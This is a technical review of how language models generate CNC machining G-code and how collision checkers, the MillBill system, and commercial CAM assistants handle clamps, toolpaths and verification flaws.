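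*RoboNav-Arm* (2026), a system for steering a robot arm through clutter, detects obstacles and adds them to the collision scene of MoveIt, a conventional motion planner. No language model has to work out a path from a list of coordinates. In simple scenes, every run was free of collisions. The success rate fell to 93.3% and 83.3% in more constrained scenes, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of moving in tight spaces. The percentages don't carry over to machining, because a robot arm has more ways around an obstacle than a three-axis mill, but they do show that a planner with a map of the obstacles can still fail in tight spaces.

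None of these systems gives a language model the position of a clamp, asks it for G-code and counts the collisions.

### The missing experiment

The experiment would be cheap. A tester would give the same model the same machining tasks with different prompts and count how many of the programs hit a clamp. Two prompts, with and without coordinates, would be the minimum, but they would leave a doubt, because merely mentioning clamps might make the model raise the tool higher. Four versions would settle more:

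| What the prompt contains | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The task only | How often the model hits clamps by default |
| The task and a remark that clamps hold the part | Whether a reminder is enough |
| The task and the clamps' exact coordinates | How much the positions add |
| The task and coordinates enlarged by ε | Whether the margin prevents near misses and strikes |

The clamps should vary in height and position, and some should be well clear of the path. Otherwise a model that always raises the tool to Z25 could get a perfect score without using the coordinates. The number of obstacles should vary too, because a model might overlook the two that matter in a list of 40.

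Besides counting strikes, the tester would have to check that the program makes the part, since a program that never moves the tool hits nothing. The tester would also have to record how long the program takes. If a model responds to one of the first two prompts by asking where the clamps are, the tester should count that response separately, since it is the best answer available. All the counts should come from the first attempt, before any checker has sent an error message, because that is what Lee's claim is about.

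Much of the software already exists. The code for *MillBill* is public, and its simulator can determine for any point in space whether a program's moves would remove material there. It treats rapid moves as though they cut, so it notices when one goes through something solid. A tester could fill each clamp with points and count a strike whenever a move removes one. The test for a point p is whether, at some moment during the move,

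$$d\le R \quad\text{and}\quad p_z\ge c_z+\eta(d)$$

where d is the horizontal distance from the point to the tool's axis, R is the tool's radius, c<sub>z</sub> is the height of the tip, and η(d) is how far the cutting edge lies above the tip at that distance. Take the point X6 Y30 Z10, inside the clamp on the two-hole plate. During N80 the drill's axis passes straight through it, so d and η are both zero. The tip is at Z5, and 10 is more than 5, so the simulator would register a strike. With the tip at Z20 it would not.

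The simulator assumes that rapid moves are straight, so for machines on which they bend, the tester would have to split each move into straight segments. The simulator also leaves out the tool holder. Modeling it would require a second, wider cylinder above the cutter.

The number of programs needed depends on how common strikes are. If 30% of programs hit a clamp without coordinates in the prompt and 10% do with them, about 60 programs per prompt would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Rarer strikes require more programs. Even with no strikes in 100 programs, the true rate could be as high as 3%. *MillBill* allowed its frontier agents $2 per part. At that limit, running 100 tasks with each of the four prompts would cost at most $800, which may be less than the cost of repairing one damaged spindle.

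## Checking the toolpath and reporting the conflict to the model

A model that has the clamp's coordinates in its prompt can still write a program that hits the clamp. *Geometry-Aligned LLM Fine-Tuning for Sequential Narrow-Opening Planning* (2026) notes that language model output normally has no geometric guarantees, so other software usually checks for collisions. Lee similarly proposes a separate checker for machining. The model writes the G-code, and the checker tests it against the workspace and reports any collision to the model in a message with coordinates. GLLM's correction loop also returns error messages, but it compares the program with a path the user approved, not with the objects on the table.

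Lee published the idea in two papers in May 2026. *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* defines the checker, and *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* connects it to a language model. Neither paper reports running the checker on a real program, so its treatment of the two-hole plate has to be worked out by hand from the published rules.

### Space as a grid of cubes

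The checker divides the workspace into small cubes called voxels and labels each one as tool, environment (the fixtures and the machine), stock or empty. To find the voxel for a coordinate, the software multiplies the coordinate by a scale factor and rounds down. With a factor of 1, the voxels are 1 mm wide and X6.7 falls in voxel 6.

Voxel models are well established in machining, according to *A Cyber-Physical Machine Tool Framework with a Real-Time Machining Process Digital Twin* (2026), which uses one to track a workpiece during cutting. Its model stores a number between 0 and 1 in each voxel, based on how close the tool has come, so it can locate a surface inside a voxel. Each of Lee's labels applies to a whole voxel, so greater precision requires smaller voxels, and their number grows quickly. A machine with 600 by 400 by 450 mm of travel needs 108 million voxels at 1 mm, but 108 trillion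 at 0.01 mm. Lee lists this growth as a problem for future work.

For each move, the checker computes the swept volume, which is all the space the tool passes through. It does this with the Minkowski sum, the operation that enlarged the clamp in Lee's prompt:

$$V_{\text{path}}=\text{path}\oplus V_{\text{tool}}\oplus B_\varepsilon$$

Here "path" is the set of positions the tool's tip may occupy. The first sum places a copy of the tool at each of those positions. The second adds the safety margin.

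In line N80 of the two-hole program, the drill sweeps X 3 to 9 and Y 7 to 53, from Z5 upwards. With ε = 2 mm, the swept volume grows to X 1 to 11 and Y 5 to 55, from Z3 upwards.

For a feed move, the checker traces the path with Bresenham's algorithm, a method devised for digital plotters that picks the grid cells closest to a straight line. For a rapid move, it treats the whole box between the start and the destination as the path, because the tool may not travel in a straight line.

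The rounding needs more care than the papers give it. With 1 mm voxels, rounding down both the tool's position and its dimensions can remove almost 1 mm of the margin. The two papers also define the margin differently. One includes voxels exactly ε from the centre, while the other excludes them, which reduces a nominal 2 mm margin to 1 mm. Together, the rounding and the exclusion could reduce a 2 mm margin to almost nothing.

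Taken literally, the rounding rule would even report a collision before the program starts. The underside of the clamp and the top of the plate are both at Z0, so the rule would assign the same layer of voxels to both solids. Assigning each solid only the voxels it at least partly fills fixes this, and the check then gives the correct result for the two-hole plate.

### Ownership of space

Computer scientists John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic to reason about programs that share memory. Its main operator is the separating conjunction, written with an asterisk. P * Q holds only if the memory can be divided into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other. An ordinary "and" would allow P and Q to describe the same part.

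Lee treats each voxel as a memory address and each label as its owner. The point X6 Y30 Z10 lies inside the clamp, and the drill passes through it during N80. The checker would have to establish this:

$$(6,30,10)\mapsto\text{Tool}\;*\;(6,30,10)\mapsto\text{Environment}$$

The statement can't be true, because one address can't belong to two separate parts of memory. Lee calls this a "spatial data race", after the error in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination.

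Each motion command has a rule, written as a precondition, the command and a postcondition. If the precondition holds, the command can't cause a collision, and the postcondition describes the workspace afterwards. For G00, the swept volume must contain no fixtures and no stock:

$$V_{\text{path}}\cap(C_{\text{env}}\cup C_{\text{stock}})=\varnothing$$

For G01, the tool may pass through stock, because that is how it cuts, but not through fixtures. Apart from the space the tool already occupies, every voxel it enters must be stock or empty:

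$$V_{\text{path}}\setminus V_{\text{start}}\subseteq C_{\text{stock}}\cup C_{\text{empty}}$$

After the cut, the checker marks the stock inside the swept volume as empty. A rapid move can then pass through the hole that an earlier feed move made.

### The two-hole plate

The original program passes the check as far as N70. The first hole is far enough from the clamp, and N60 removes the material that would block the drill on its way out.

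N80 fails. The clamp fills X -20 to 12, Y 20 to 40 and Z 0 to 15, and the enlarged drill sweeps X 1 to 11, Y 5 to 55 and everything above Z3. They overlap in X 1 to 11, Y 20 to 40 and Z 3 to 15, which is 2,400 voxels. Listing all of them would swamp the prompt, so Lee's checker sends the model only the smallest box that contains them, along with the line that failed and an instruction. Following Lee's template, the message would look roughly like this:

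```
COLLISION at N80 G00 X6. Y50.
The tool's path enters the environment within
X 1 to 11, Y 20 to 40, Z 3 to 15.
Rewrite the moves between N70 and N90 to avoid these bounds.
Consider raising the tool in Z before moving it sideways.
```

The model receives this conflict report with the original request and the faulty program. The best repair is to change N70, the line before the one that failed. If N70 becomes `G00 Z20.`, the enlarged drill crosses with its lower end at Z18, 3 mm above the clamp, and the rest of the program also passes the check.

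The checker would still reject N80 if the model changed it to a feed move, because neither G00 nor G01 may enter the environment. This is an advantage over GLLM's rule against rapid moves while cutting, which a model could satisfy by driving the drill into the clamp at feed rate.

### What the message leaves out

The box in the message describes the overlap between the drill and the clamp, not the whole clamp. Because the drill extends well above the clamp, the top of the box is also the top of the clamp, and the model can use that height to route the tool over the clamp.

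The conflict message doesn't give a model enough information to route the drill around the clamp. It gives X11 as the edge of the conflict, so the model might move the crossing to X13. The enlarged drill then sweeps X 8 to 18, and a new message reports a conflict in X 8 to 12. If the model moves the crossing to X15, there is still a conflict in X 10 to 12. The centre of the drill has to stay at X17 or beyond, which the model could have worked out at once if the message had included the clamp's full dimensions. The checker could easily look these up if each fixture had its own label, instead of one label for the whole environment.

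*Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) uses a conventional motion planner to test plans for a two-armed robot. If a plan fails, the software collects details such as which two objects collided and at which step. It then fills in a template with the failed action, the arm and the collision, which the model uses to revise the plan. For the two-hole plate, adding "drill hits clamp 1" to the message would be a small change and would help the model find the line of its prompt to reread.

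The message may also cover only one problem at a time. Under Lee's rules, a collision puts the checker into a fault state, and the rules don't define what the workspace looks like afterwards. A program that crosses clamps in 12 places could therefore need 12 rounds, unless the model uses the first message to fix the other 11 crossings too.

Some repairs pass the check but ruin the part. Suppose the plate sits on a vacuum table without a clamp, and N70 raises the drill only to Z-1. The checker rejects N80 because its rapid move goes through stock. If the model changes N80 to G01, the program passes, since the rules allow feed moves to cut stock. The drill then cuts a groove 1 mm deep from one hole to the other, unless it breaks first. The rules don't describe the finished part, so the checker can't distinguish this groove from an intended cut.

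### Safe rapids that the checker rejects

Lee expects the loop to converge quickly because the checker gives "absolute, zero-false-positive spatial feedback". The rule for G00 contradicts this.

Suppose the drill is at X6 Y10 Z30 and the program sends it to X50 Y50 Z5 in one rapid move. The box between those points covers X 6 to 50, Y 10 to 50 and Z 5 to 30. With the drill's width and the margin added, the box overlaps the clamp in X 1 to 12, Y 20 to 40 and Z 3 to 15, so the checker rejects the move, even though the drill would clear the clamp. On a straight path, the drill is still almost 10 mm above the top of the clamp when the drill's edge passes the right-hand face. If all three axes move at the same speed, as on some machines with bent rapids, the gap is 6 mm.

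The rejection is reasonable when the machine's behaviour is unknown. If Z moved twice as fast as X and Y, the drill would clip the corner of the clamp. The box also catches the repair in which the drill climbs from Z5 to Z20 while it crosses, which is unsafe on some controls. But on a control that coordinates its axes, the diagonal descent is safe, so rejecting it is a false alarm.

A setting for the type of control would remove most of these false alarms. Cimatron's *In-Motion Collision Checks* describes such a setting for machines with rotating tables. By default, the simulator assumes that the machine compensates perfectly for the table's rotation throughout a move, but the user can set it to assume otherwise.

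Lee's extension to five-axis machines, which turn the workpiece while the tool moves, is stricter still. It compares the whole volume the tool sweeps during a rapid move with the whole volume the workpiece sweeps, so the tool and workpiece count as colliding even if they pass through the same spot a second apart.

A false alarm usually adds little machining time. The model can split the diagonal move into a sideways rapid at Z30 and a vertical one down to Z5, which takes perhaps a tenth of a second longer. The false alarm does more harm in the feedback loop, because the model receives an instruction to avoid a volume that its planned path may never enter.

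### The wall that vanishes

The rule for G01 has a more dangerous flaw, which lets a real collision go undetected. The rule deletes stock from the model over the whole swept volume, and in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* that volume includes the safety margin. The checker therefore models every cut as wider than it is.

This does no harm for a single cut. N60 drills a hole with a radius of 3 mm, which the model records as 5 mm. When the drill retracts, the checker adds the same 2 mm to the drill's radius, so the drill fits the recorded hole exactly.

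Adding ε to the cutter radius can cause an error when two cuts are side by side. For example, a milling cutter with a radius of 5 mm might mill two slots along Y in a plate with no clamp near the cut. Both slots are 5 mm deep, and they are centred on X30 and X43, 13 mm apart. The real slots cover X 25 to 35 and X 38 to 48, which leaves a wall 3 mm thick between them. With ε = 2, the slots in the model cover X 23 to 37 and X 36 to 50. Those ranges overlap, so no wall is left in the model.

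Suppose the program then uses G00 X30. to return the cutter to the first slot for a finishing pass, without raising it from Z-5. The checker has already removed all the stock in the enlarged path from its stock model, so it approves the move, but the real cutter hits a 3 mm wall at the machine's top speed.

The same happens to any wall up to twice the margin in thickness. If the slots are a distance s apart and the cutter has radius R, the wall between them is s - 2R thick, and it disappears from the model when

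$$s-2R\le 2\varepsilon$$

With a 2 mm margin, walls up to 4 mm thick disappear. A larger margin makes even thicker walls disappear, although it should make the check safer.

The simplest repair, deleting only the true width of the cut, would make the checker reject N70 and every other rapid retract from a drilled hole if the checker still widened the tool for rapid moves. The enlarged drill would overlap the wall of its own hole.

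A better repair is to widen the tool by ε only when checking for collisions with fixtures, whose positions are uncertain. The checker would use the tool's true width to remove stock and to test rapid moves against the remaining stock.

| How the checker treats stock | Rapid through the 3 mm wall | Rapid retract from a drilled hole |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the enlarged width, tests the enlarged tool (as published) | Approves it | Approves it |
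| Deletes the true width, tests the enlarged tool | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Deletes the true width, tests the true tool; keeps ε for fixtures | Rejects it | Approves it |

The last option also has a drawback, because a rapid move only 0.1 mm above rough stock could pass the check. *MillBill* includes a cruder check that flags rapid moves below the top of the stock, and it would catch the move through the wall.

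Lee's other paper defines the margin ε, but its step-by-step procedure never adds it to the tool. As a result, thin walls don't vanish, but the clamp has no margin unless the user enters an oversized tool.

### Commands and tools that the rules don't cover

The published rules cover G00, G01 and the assignment of values to variables, but not arcs or canned cycles such as the drilling cycles on a Haas mill. Software could first convert both into short straight moves. *MillBill*'s simulator does this for arcs, using chords that stay within 0.01 mm of the true curve.

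Commands that change what the coordinates mean are harder to handle. The two-hole program uses G54 and G43, as well as G53, which makes N110 refer to machine home. Lee's procedure starts the tool at X0 Y0 Z0 and treats that point as home, but in this program X0 Y0 Z0 is the front left corner of the plate. The checker would start with the drill's tip on the plate and reject N40, the first move.

The checker can misread a line without reporting a conflict. If it ignored the G53 in N110, it would read "Z0." as a rapid move down to the surface of the plate. The drill is over the second hole, where the stock has already been removed, so the checker would approve that move, even though the machine actually raises the drill to home.

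The single label for tools also causes errors. Suppose the drill sticks out of its holder by only 8 mm and the program drills 10 mm deep at X80 Y30, far from the clamp. The holder would press 2 mm into the plate. If the checker's tool model includes the holder, the G01 rule treats this as cutting and deletes a wide disc of plate. If the tool model leaves the holder out, the checker can't detect a holder hitting a clamp. Separate labels for the cutting edge and everything above it would solve both problems.

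### What Lee tested

The evidence for the checker consists of one-dimensional examples. In the main example, Lee uses a line of 11 positions, numbered 0 to 10, with a tool one position wide. Stock occupies positions 4 to 6 and a clamp occupies 8 and 9. A rapid from 0 to 3 passes because 1 to 3 are empty. A feed move to 6 passes and removes the stock. A rapid from 6 to 9 fails because the tool would hit the clamp at 8 and 9.

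These examples show how the rules work, but not the problems with boxes and walls. On a line, the box around a rapid is the same as the straight path. The tool also has no width and the examples use no margin, so the checker never deletes more than the tool cuts.

Read strictly, the definitions reject even the first safe move. An assertion holds only if it covers every position in the workspace, but the assertion for the rapid to 3 covers only four of the 11. Adding "* true", which Lee uses in another formula to stand for everything else, would fix the assertion. The first run of an implementation would probably have exposed this small mistake.

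Lee says that full experimental validation is still under way and plans a comparison with Vericut, a commercial program that simulates machining. Formal analysis of G-code is further along in 3D printing. In *Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing*, He, Nandi and Pai (2025) also cover only straight moves, but they turned their rules into a working tool, GlitchFinder. Under these rules, a G0 move adds nothing to the printed object, while a G1 move adds a box as wide as the nozzle and as high as the layer. In tests on 58 real CAD models, GlitchFinder was particularly good at finding features too small to print properly. It also showed where two popular programs produced different results from the same model. GlitchFinder doesn't check for collisions, so these results don't directly support Lee's checker, but they show that rules of this kind can be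 useful on real files.

### Whether the loop ends

Even a perfect checker would not guarantee a finished program. Lee's loop ends only when the checker approves every move, and the papers set no limit on the number of attempts. The model could keep returning the same faulty program or alternate between two faulty versions. The loop only adds text to the prompt, so the model can still output coordinates inside the conflict, although Lee writes that the feedback "penalizes the probability weights" of those coordinates.

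Some jobs also have no solution. If the clamp covered one of the hole positions, no toolpath could drill that hole without a collision, and the loop would go on until somebody stopped it. The system therefore needs a limit on attempts and a way to tell the operator that the setup has to change, in this case by moving the clamp.

*MillBill* handles this better. It stops after at most three builds and keeps the best one, judged first by the number of safety problems and then by accuracy. It also recognises errors that no cutter in its library could avoid, such as those in a sharp internal corner, and doesn't ask the model to fix them. Most of the gain came from the first round of corrections, which raised the share of the surface within tolerance from 95.6% to 97.2%. The second round raised it to 97.4%.

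In one case, the first build had cut too deep on 7.51% of the part's surface. The feedback linked each error to its feature and to the last operation that had cut there. The model removed the deburring operation, and the second build had no cuts that were too deep, with 99.92% of the surface within tolerance. The model didn't have to calculate any coordinates, because *MillBill* lets it choose only from a short list of changes, such as another tool or a different depth of cut. In Lee's loop, the model has to rewrite the path itself, and the Qwen agent that wrote its own G-code failed at that even with feedback. A stronger model would probably do much better on a task as simple as raising a drill over a clamp, but nobody has measured how many rounds it would need.

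### Proof and simulation

Lee argues that ordinary simulation is good at showing a particular path but can't prove it safe, and that it may miss collisions because real motion is continuous. This is true of some simulators. Siemens' *NX Logic of collision detection function* explains how NX simulates measuring machines, which touch a part with a probe to check its dimensions. The software moves the models along the path in steps and checks for overlaps at each step, so it can miss a collision if the steps are too long. Siemens recommends steps of no more than half the size of the smallest feature, typically 0.5 mm.

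For a drill, the risk at that setting is tiny. Checking a drill of 3 mm radius every 0.5 mm misses only a sliver about 0.01 mm deep on each side of its path. Rounding to 1 mm voxels can introduce a much larger error.

*Checking a Path Segment* (LaValle, 2020) explains how distance measurements can also guarantee a collision-free path, without separation logic. If the nearest obstacle is a distance d away and no point of the moving object travels further than d, the object can't hit anything during that move. The software moves the object by that distance, measures again and repeats. For the corrected crossing at Z20, eight measurements are enough to show that the drill clears the clamp along the whole 40 mm. LaValle adds that some applications still use fixed steps because the exact methods are harder to program and often slower.

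Commercial simulators already test swept volumes. MachineWorks, whose software other companies build into their products, bases its collision detection on the volumes that the tool, the holder and the parts of the machine sweep as they move. It guarantees that each swept volume stays within a set tolerance of the true surface. Vericut's *CNC Simulation for the Machinery and Tooling Industry* states that the program checks the entire path of travel. Users can also put "near-miss zones" around components, which work much like ε. The errors Vericut lists as detectable include contact with material during rapid moves, collisions with clamps, and collisions of the tool's shank and holder. These are the vendors' own descriptions, but the functions are standard and customers can easily check them. *MillBill*'s simulator also tests the cutter's exact swept volume, without voxels.

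Before the proof begins, Lee's checker replaces every variable with a number and every object with a list of voxels. The proof then only has to check whether two lists share a voxel, which a simulator also does. The result applies to one program, one tool and one setup.

Proofs about motion can cover many cases at once. *Formalization of Robot Collision Detection Method based on Conformal Geometric Algebra* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to establish a general condition for when two robot arms made of simple rounded shapes collide. The proof doesn't yet cover moving robots. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves that an algorithm for steering robots around obstacles is correct for every route it might choose, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A similar proof for machining would show that a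 program is safe for any clamp below a certain height. Lee's checker can't express this because it removes the variables to keep the proof simple.

Separation logic could still be useful for reusing a check after the setup changes. Its frame rule lets a proof about one part of memory stand when another part changes. For the corrected program, the checker could record that N80 needs X 1 to 11 and Y 5 to 55 to be empty above Z18. If a machinist later added a second clamp at the right-hand edge of the plate, the software would only have to compare the clamp with that record, without processing the G-code again. This would answer Lee's complaint that simulation has to start over whenever the setup changes. But Lee's procedure takes the fixtures as an input at the start, and its rule for G01 describes the entire workspace, so the published version doesn't reuse checks this way. A simulator could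 also save its swept volumes and compare them with a new clamp.

On machines where two tools work at once, such as lathes with two spindles, a simulation normally plays through only one timing, and a short delay on the real machine could make the tools collide. Lee's rule for parallel work assigns each tool its own region. If each program keeps its tool inside that region, the tools can't collide whatever the timing, which testing a single run can't establish.

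Lee's rule lets only one tool at a time into a space that both need, such as the point where one hands a part to the other, and requires the tool to leave the space empty. The example breaks this rule by having a tool leave a workpiece there. Requiring the space to contain either nothing or one finished part would fix the example. The machine's controls would also have to make each tool wait its turn, because a proof doesn't control how the tools move.

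## Leaving the toolpath geometry to CAM software

In Lee's loop, the language model still works out every coordinate, and the checker can only reject the result. Another approach leaves the coordinates to CAM software. The model chooses the operations, their order and the tools, and the software computes the toolpath and simulates the cut. *Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning* (2026) recommends the same split for 3D printing with robot arms, where the model coordinates and specialised software produces the numbers.

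For the two-hole plate, the language model might specify that both holes be drilled 10 mm deep with the 6 mm drill, but it would never write Z5. The CAM software would set the height at which the drill crosses between the holes, using its own settings and the objects in its model of the setup. If nobody had added the clamp to that setup model, the drill could still hit the clamp and break.

The most detailed test of this approach is *MillBill*. It takes STEP files of the part and the stock, along with the material, and produces G-code for a three-axis mill. Qwen3.8-27B makes the decisions. It is a mid-sized open model that a company can run on its own hardware, without sending its part files elsewhere. Conventional code, built around the free CAD program FreeCAD, does all the geometry.

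### How MillBill plans a part

The software starts by finding the holes, pockets and slots in the part's B-rep. A neural network called AAGNet treats the solid as a graph, with a node for each face and a link for each shared edge. It labels each face as one of 24 kinds of feature or as plain stock, and groups the faces that form the same feature. On the two-hole plate, it should group the wall and floor of each hole and label them as a blind hole. Separate code, not the network, measures the 6 mm diameter and the 10 mm depth on the exact surfaces.

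Next, the software decides which way up the part should be. It considers six orientations, one for each side of a box. An orientation is useful only if a cutter can reach the material from above, and the holder often gets in the way because it is wider than the cutter. For material at a point (x, y) and height z, the software looks for a cutter that satisfies

$$\max_{\lVert(x',y')-(x,y)\rVert\le\rho}H(x',y')-z\le L$$

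H is the height of the finished part, L is the length of cutter below the holder, and ρ is the holder's radius minus the cutter's. For a cutter with a radius of 5 mm that sticks out 50 mm from a holder with a radius of 20 mm, ρ is 15 mm. In a pocket 60 mm deep, this cutter can't reach any part of the floor within 15 mm of the wall, because the holder would hit the rim. The test can also pass places that the holder can't reach. When the cutter's edge touches a point, the holder extends beyond the area the test covers on the opposite side.

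The software begins with the orientation that exposes the most material. It adds others as long as each exposes more than 0.3% of the part's volume, with a minimum of 30 mm³. For the two-hole plate, 0.3% is 360 mm³, about the size of a 7 mm cube. The 100 test parts took 430 setups, including some that the software later discarded. On a real mill, the operator would have to clamp the part and find the work zero again for each setup.

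The language model starts work only at this point, by revising a plan the software has already drafted. The plan follows a standard sequence of reference surfaces, roughing, finishing, holes and deburring, with tools and cutting data assigned. The model can change the operations and their order, swap tools within a library of 75 cutters, and adjust speeds, feeds and depths of cut. If it puts finishing before roughing, the software corrects the order. The software also caps speeds and feeds at the machine's limits.

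### Computing and scoring the cut

FreeCAD computes the facing passes, the outer profiles and the drilling cycles. *MillBill*'s own code computes most other paths from a height map, a grid that stores the height of the finished part at each position. A check then goes through these paths in short pieces and lifts any piece that would cut into the part.

CAM software doesn't guarantee safe G-code. *MillBill* has to rewrite some of the cycles in FreeCAD's generic output, for example so that a reamer feeds out of a finished hole instead of retracting at rapid speed.

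The simulator runs the G-code on the stock, and the software compares the result with the design at 600,000 points on the part's surface. At each point, it checks for metal at four distances, up to 0.1 mm, on each side of the surface. If there is metal at all four distances outside the surface, the program has left too much. If metal is missing at all four distances inside, the program has gouged the part (cut too deep). The score is the share of the surface area with neither fault.

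The software first repairs the errors it can, for instance by adding a finishing pass with a smaller cutter, and sends only the rest to the model. In the case where this feedback led the model to drop a harmful deburring pass, the plan also called for milling the fillets (the rounded inside edges), but the software skipped that operation because it had no toolpath routine for it. The part still came out almost entirely within tolerance, so a high score doesn't prove that the software carried out every planned operation.

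### Results on 100 parts

The test parts came from GrabCAD, an online library of user-contributed models. They ranged from 5 mm to 1.84 m in length, and 90 of them needed work from more than one side. The selection excluded parts if more than 0.5% of the removable material was out of reach of a three-axis cutter. The test set therefore suits a system limited to six orientations.

| System | Parts scored | Surface within 0.1 mm | Gouged | Material left |
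|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MillBill* | 100 | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| *MillBill* without the language model | 100 | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| *MillBill* with one fixed orientation | 100 | 66.4% | 0.58% | 33.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 99 | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 100 | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| CNC-Net | 99 | 42.3% | 31.11% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 82 | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |

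CNC-Net is a neural network that must be trained separately for each shape it carves. It started from a plain box, and 41.8% of the surface matched the target shape before it cut anything.

The geometry software contributed far more than the language model. Without the model, the standard plan scored 97.0%. The model improved 43 parts and made 23 worse. Conventional code chooses the part orientations, and restricting the software to one orientation lowered the score by 31 percentage points. The model's clearest benefit was less gouging on the ten parts that needed only one setup, including the one with the deburring pass. On the other 90 parts, the gouged area was practically the same with or without the model. The model may also have helped with machining time, tool wear and surface finish, which depend on the choice of tool and speed but aren't included in the score.

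Nearly all of the increase from 7.9% to 97.4% for Qwen would remain without the model, so it doesn't show a large gain in the model's ability.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is closer than it looks from the averages. The GPT-6 Astra agent did better on 52 parts and *MillBill* on 42, with five ties. Rounded to one decimal place, the agent scored 100.0% on 29 parts and *MillBill* on one. The agent matched or beat *MillBill* on all ten single-setup parts. Its average was lower because it failed badly more often, scoring below 90% on 18 parts compared with five for *MillBill*. One part, on which it scored only 1.1%, accounts for almost a third of the gap. When the tolerance was 0.05 mm instead of 0.1 mm, the agent was slightly ahead, at 90.2% to 89.3%.

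*MillBill* also had the advantage of feedback. Its correction loop uses the same simulator that computes the final score, while the GPT-6 Astra agent got no feedback. With only one build, *MillBill* scored 95.6%, a lead of 1.3 points. The most useful next test would be to give GPT-6 Astra the same feedback or the same geometry software. For now, the results support leaving geometry to software when the model is small or when an occasional ruined part would be expensive. They don't show that a frontier model is usually worse at computing toolpaths.

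### Clamps and holders in MillBill

*MillBill* does not model fixtures or the limits of the machine's travel, and it includes the tool holder only in a rough test of reach. The 97.4% figure therefore measures gouging and leftover material, not collisions with fixtures.

On the two-hole plate, a drilling cycle that crossed at Z5 would score the same as one that crossed at Z20, because the simulator would show two good holes in both cases. The score ignores the machine's travel as well as the clamps. Six of the test parts are longer than the travel of a typical machining centre, so such a machine could not run their programs, yet *MillBill* averaged 98.8% on them.

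Adding clamps looks feasible. If the height map stored the top of the clamp along with the part, the check that lifts paths away from the part would also lift them over the clamp. But that check covers only paths that *MillBill*'s own code computes, and FreeCAD computes the drilling cycles. The check would therefore miss the strike on the two-hole plate, so the simulator would have to include the clamp as well. Choosing orientations in which a vise can grip the part would be harder, because the software would have to work out where the jaws go and which surfaces remain to hold after earlier cuts.

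### Correcting an existing toolpath

A model can do a much smaller job than planning the whole part. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support*, started with toolpaths from Siemens NX. They cut 16 titanium rotor blades, scanned them, and built a system called MAKA to suggest corrections. One simulator estimates how far the machine will stray from the programmed path, and another estimates how much the thin blade bends under the cutter.

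MAKA divides the work among four agents. One interprets the request, one runs calculations, one looks up machining knowledge, and a critic reviews the result. Each number in a recommendation must come from a software tool, and each correction must stay within set limits. If the result still fails the critic's review after a fixed number of rounds, the case goes to a person.

The cutting tool was tilted by 25 degrees, so a correction Δ along its axis has to be split between the stored length and the stored radius:

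$$\Delta_{\text{length}}=\Delta\cos25^\circ,\qquad\Delta_{\text{radius}}=\Delta\sin25^\circ$$

For a correction of 0.1 mm, that gives 0.091 mm and 0.042 mm. A language model could get this calculation wrong, but in MAKA it only has to call the function that does it.

Calling the right functions was also difficult. Hoang and colleagues tested six open models on 75 questions about the blades. On questions that needed two linked calculations, one model's success rate was 87.5 percentage points higher with MAKA than when it worked alone with the same tools. In another test, they removed about 30% of the hints about which tools to use, and the critic fully repaired 61% of the affected cases.

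In simulation, the corrections reduced the blade's error from about 0.25 mm to about 0.025 mm over most of its surface. Hoang and colleagues did not cut a blade with the corrections or report any test for fixture collisions. Still, changes of around a tenth of a millimetre are unlikely to push a tool into a clamp that the original path cleared by several millimetres.

In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to both choose the operations and generate the toolpaths. They trained it on data from about 50,000 synthetic machining jobs and kept 800 real ones for testing. After each operation, the network estimates the remaining material and uses the estimate to generate the next path. When they withheld the estimate from the path generator, material removal became much less accurate but the choice of operations hardly changed, so a correct list of operations is not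 enough to make the part. Like *MillBill*, *CNCGEN* scores gouging and leftover material. Its records describe the stock, the part and the toolpaths, but not fixtures.

### AI assistants in commercial CAM software

Siemens describes two kinds of AI in CAM software: chat assistants, and tools that suggest how to machine a selected feature. Its NX software includes a tool of the second kind. According to Eckhoff's *What's New in CAM for NX 2512*, the user selects a face and a language model proposes three sets of operations, tools and cutting parameters, based partly on the shop's earlier programs. An expert has to choose among them.

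A chat assistant in Autodesk's Fusion can operate the CAM software directly. Autodesk (2026) released it as a preview in March, with example commands that create a roughing operation, move the work zero to a point on the stock, or delete every milling setup. Krenisky (2026), in *Autodesk Assistant Enters a New Era*, says it can also select tools. Autodesk warns that some actions may fail or behave inconsistently, and advises users to ask for a plan before running anything and to check the output against their shop's standards. Autodesk says that by April the assistant could reach almost all of Fusion's functions.

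Fusion also has a built-in server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. DEVELOP3D's *The Case for AI in Design & Manufacturing* explains that this lets outside models such as Claude work with Fusion. A shop could therefore give a frontier model the same kind of job that Qwen has in *MillBill* and leave the toolpath geometry to a commercial CAM package.

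Mastercam's Copilot does less. It answers questions from the product's documentation, creates machine groups (the containers for a machine's operations), and edits feeds and spindle speeds. Changing a feed rate can break a tool, but it doesn't move the path towards a clamp. Mastercam says that Copilot asks for confirmation before making changes. Mastercam's *AI That Actually Knows Your Software* reports that Copilot moved into full production with the 2026.R2 release. MTDCNC's *Mastercam Launches Mastercam 2026 R2 with Accelerated Simulation and AI Assisted Programming* reports that it supports about 200 toolpath types, and that collision detection and material removal simulation are separate functions.

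CloudNC's CAM Assist, which engineering students used in the San Diego workshop, also works with NX. CloudNC's *CAM Assist 2.0 for NX* describes a version that lets the user review and adjust the machining strategy before the software creates any toolpaths. Fixtures need a separate step. CloudNC's *Fixture Management* documents a Fusion add-on that generates "avoidance geometry", which the user can select in CAM Assist.

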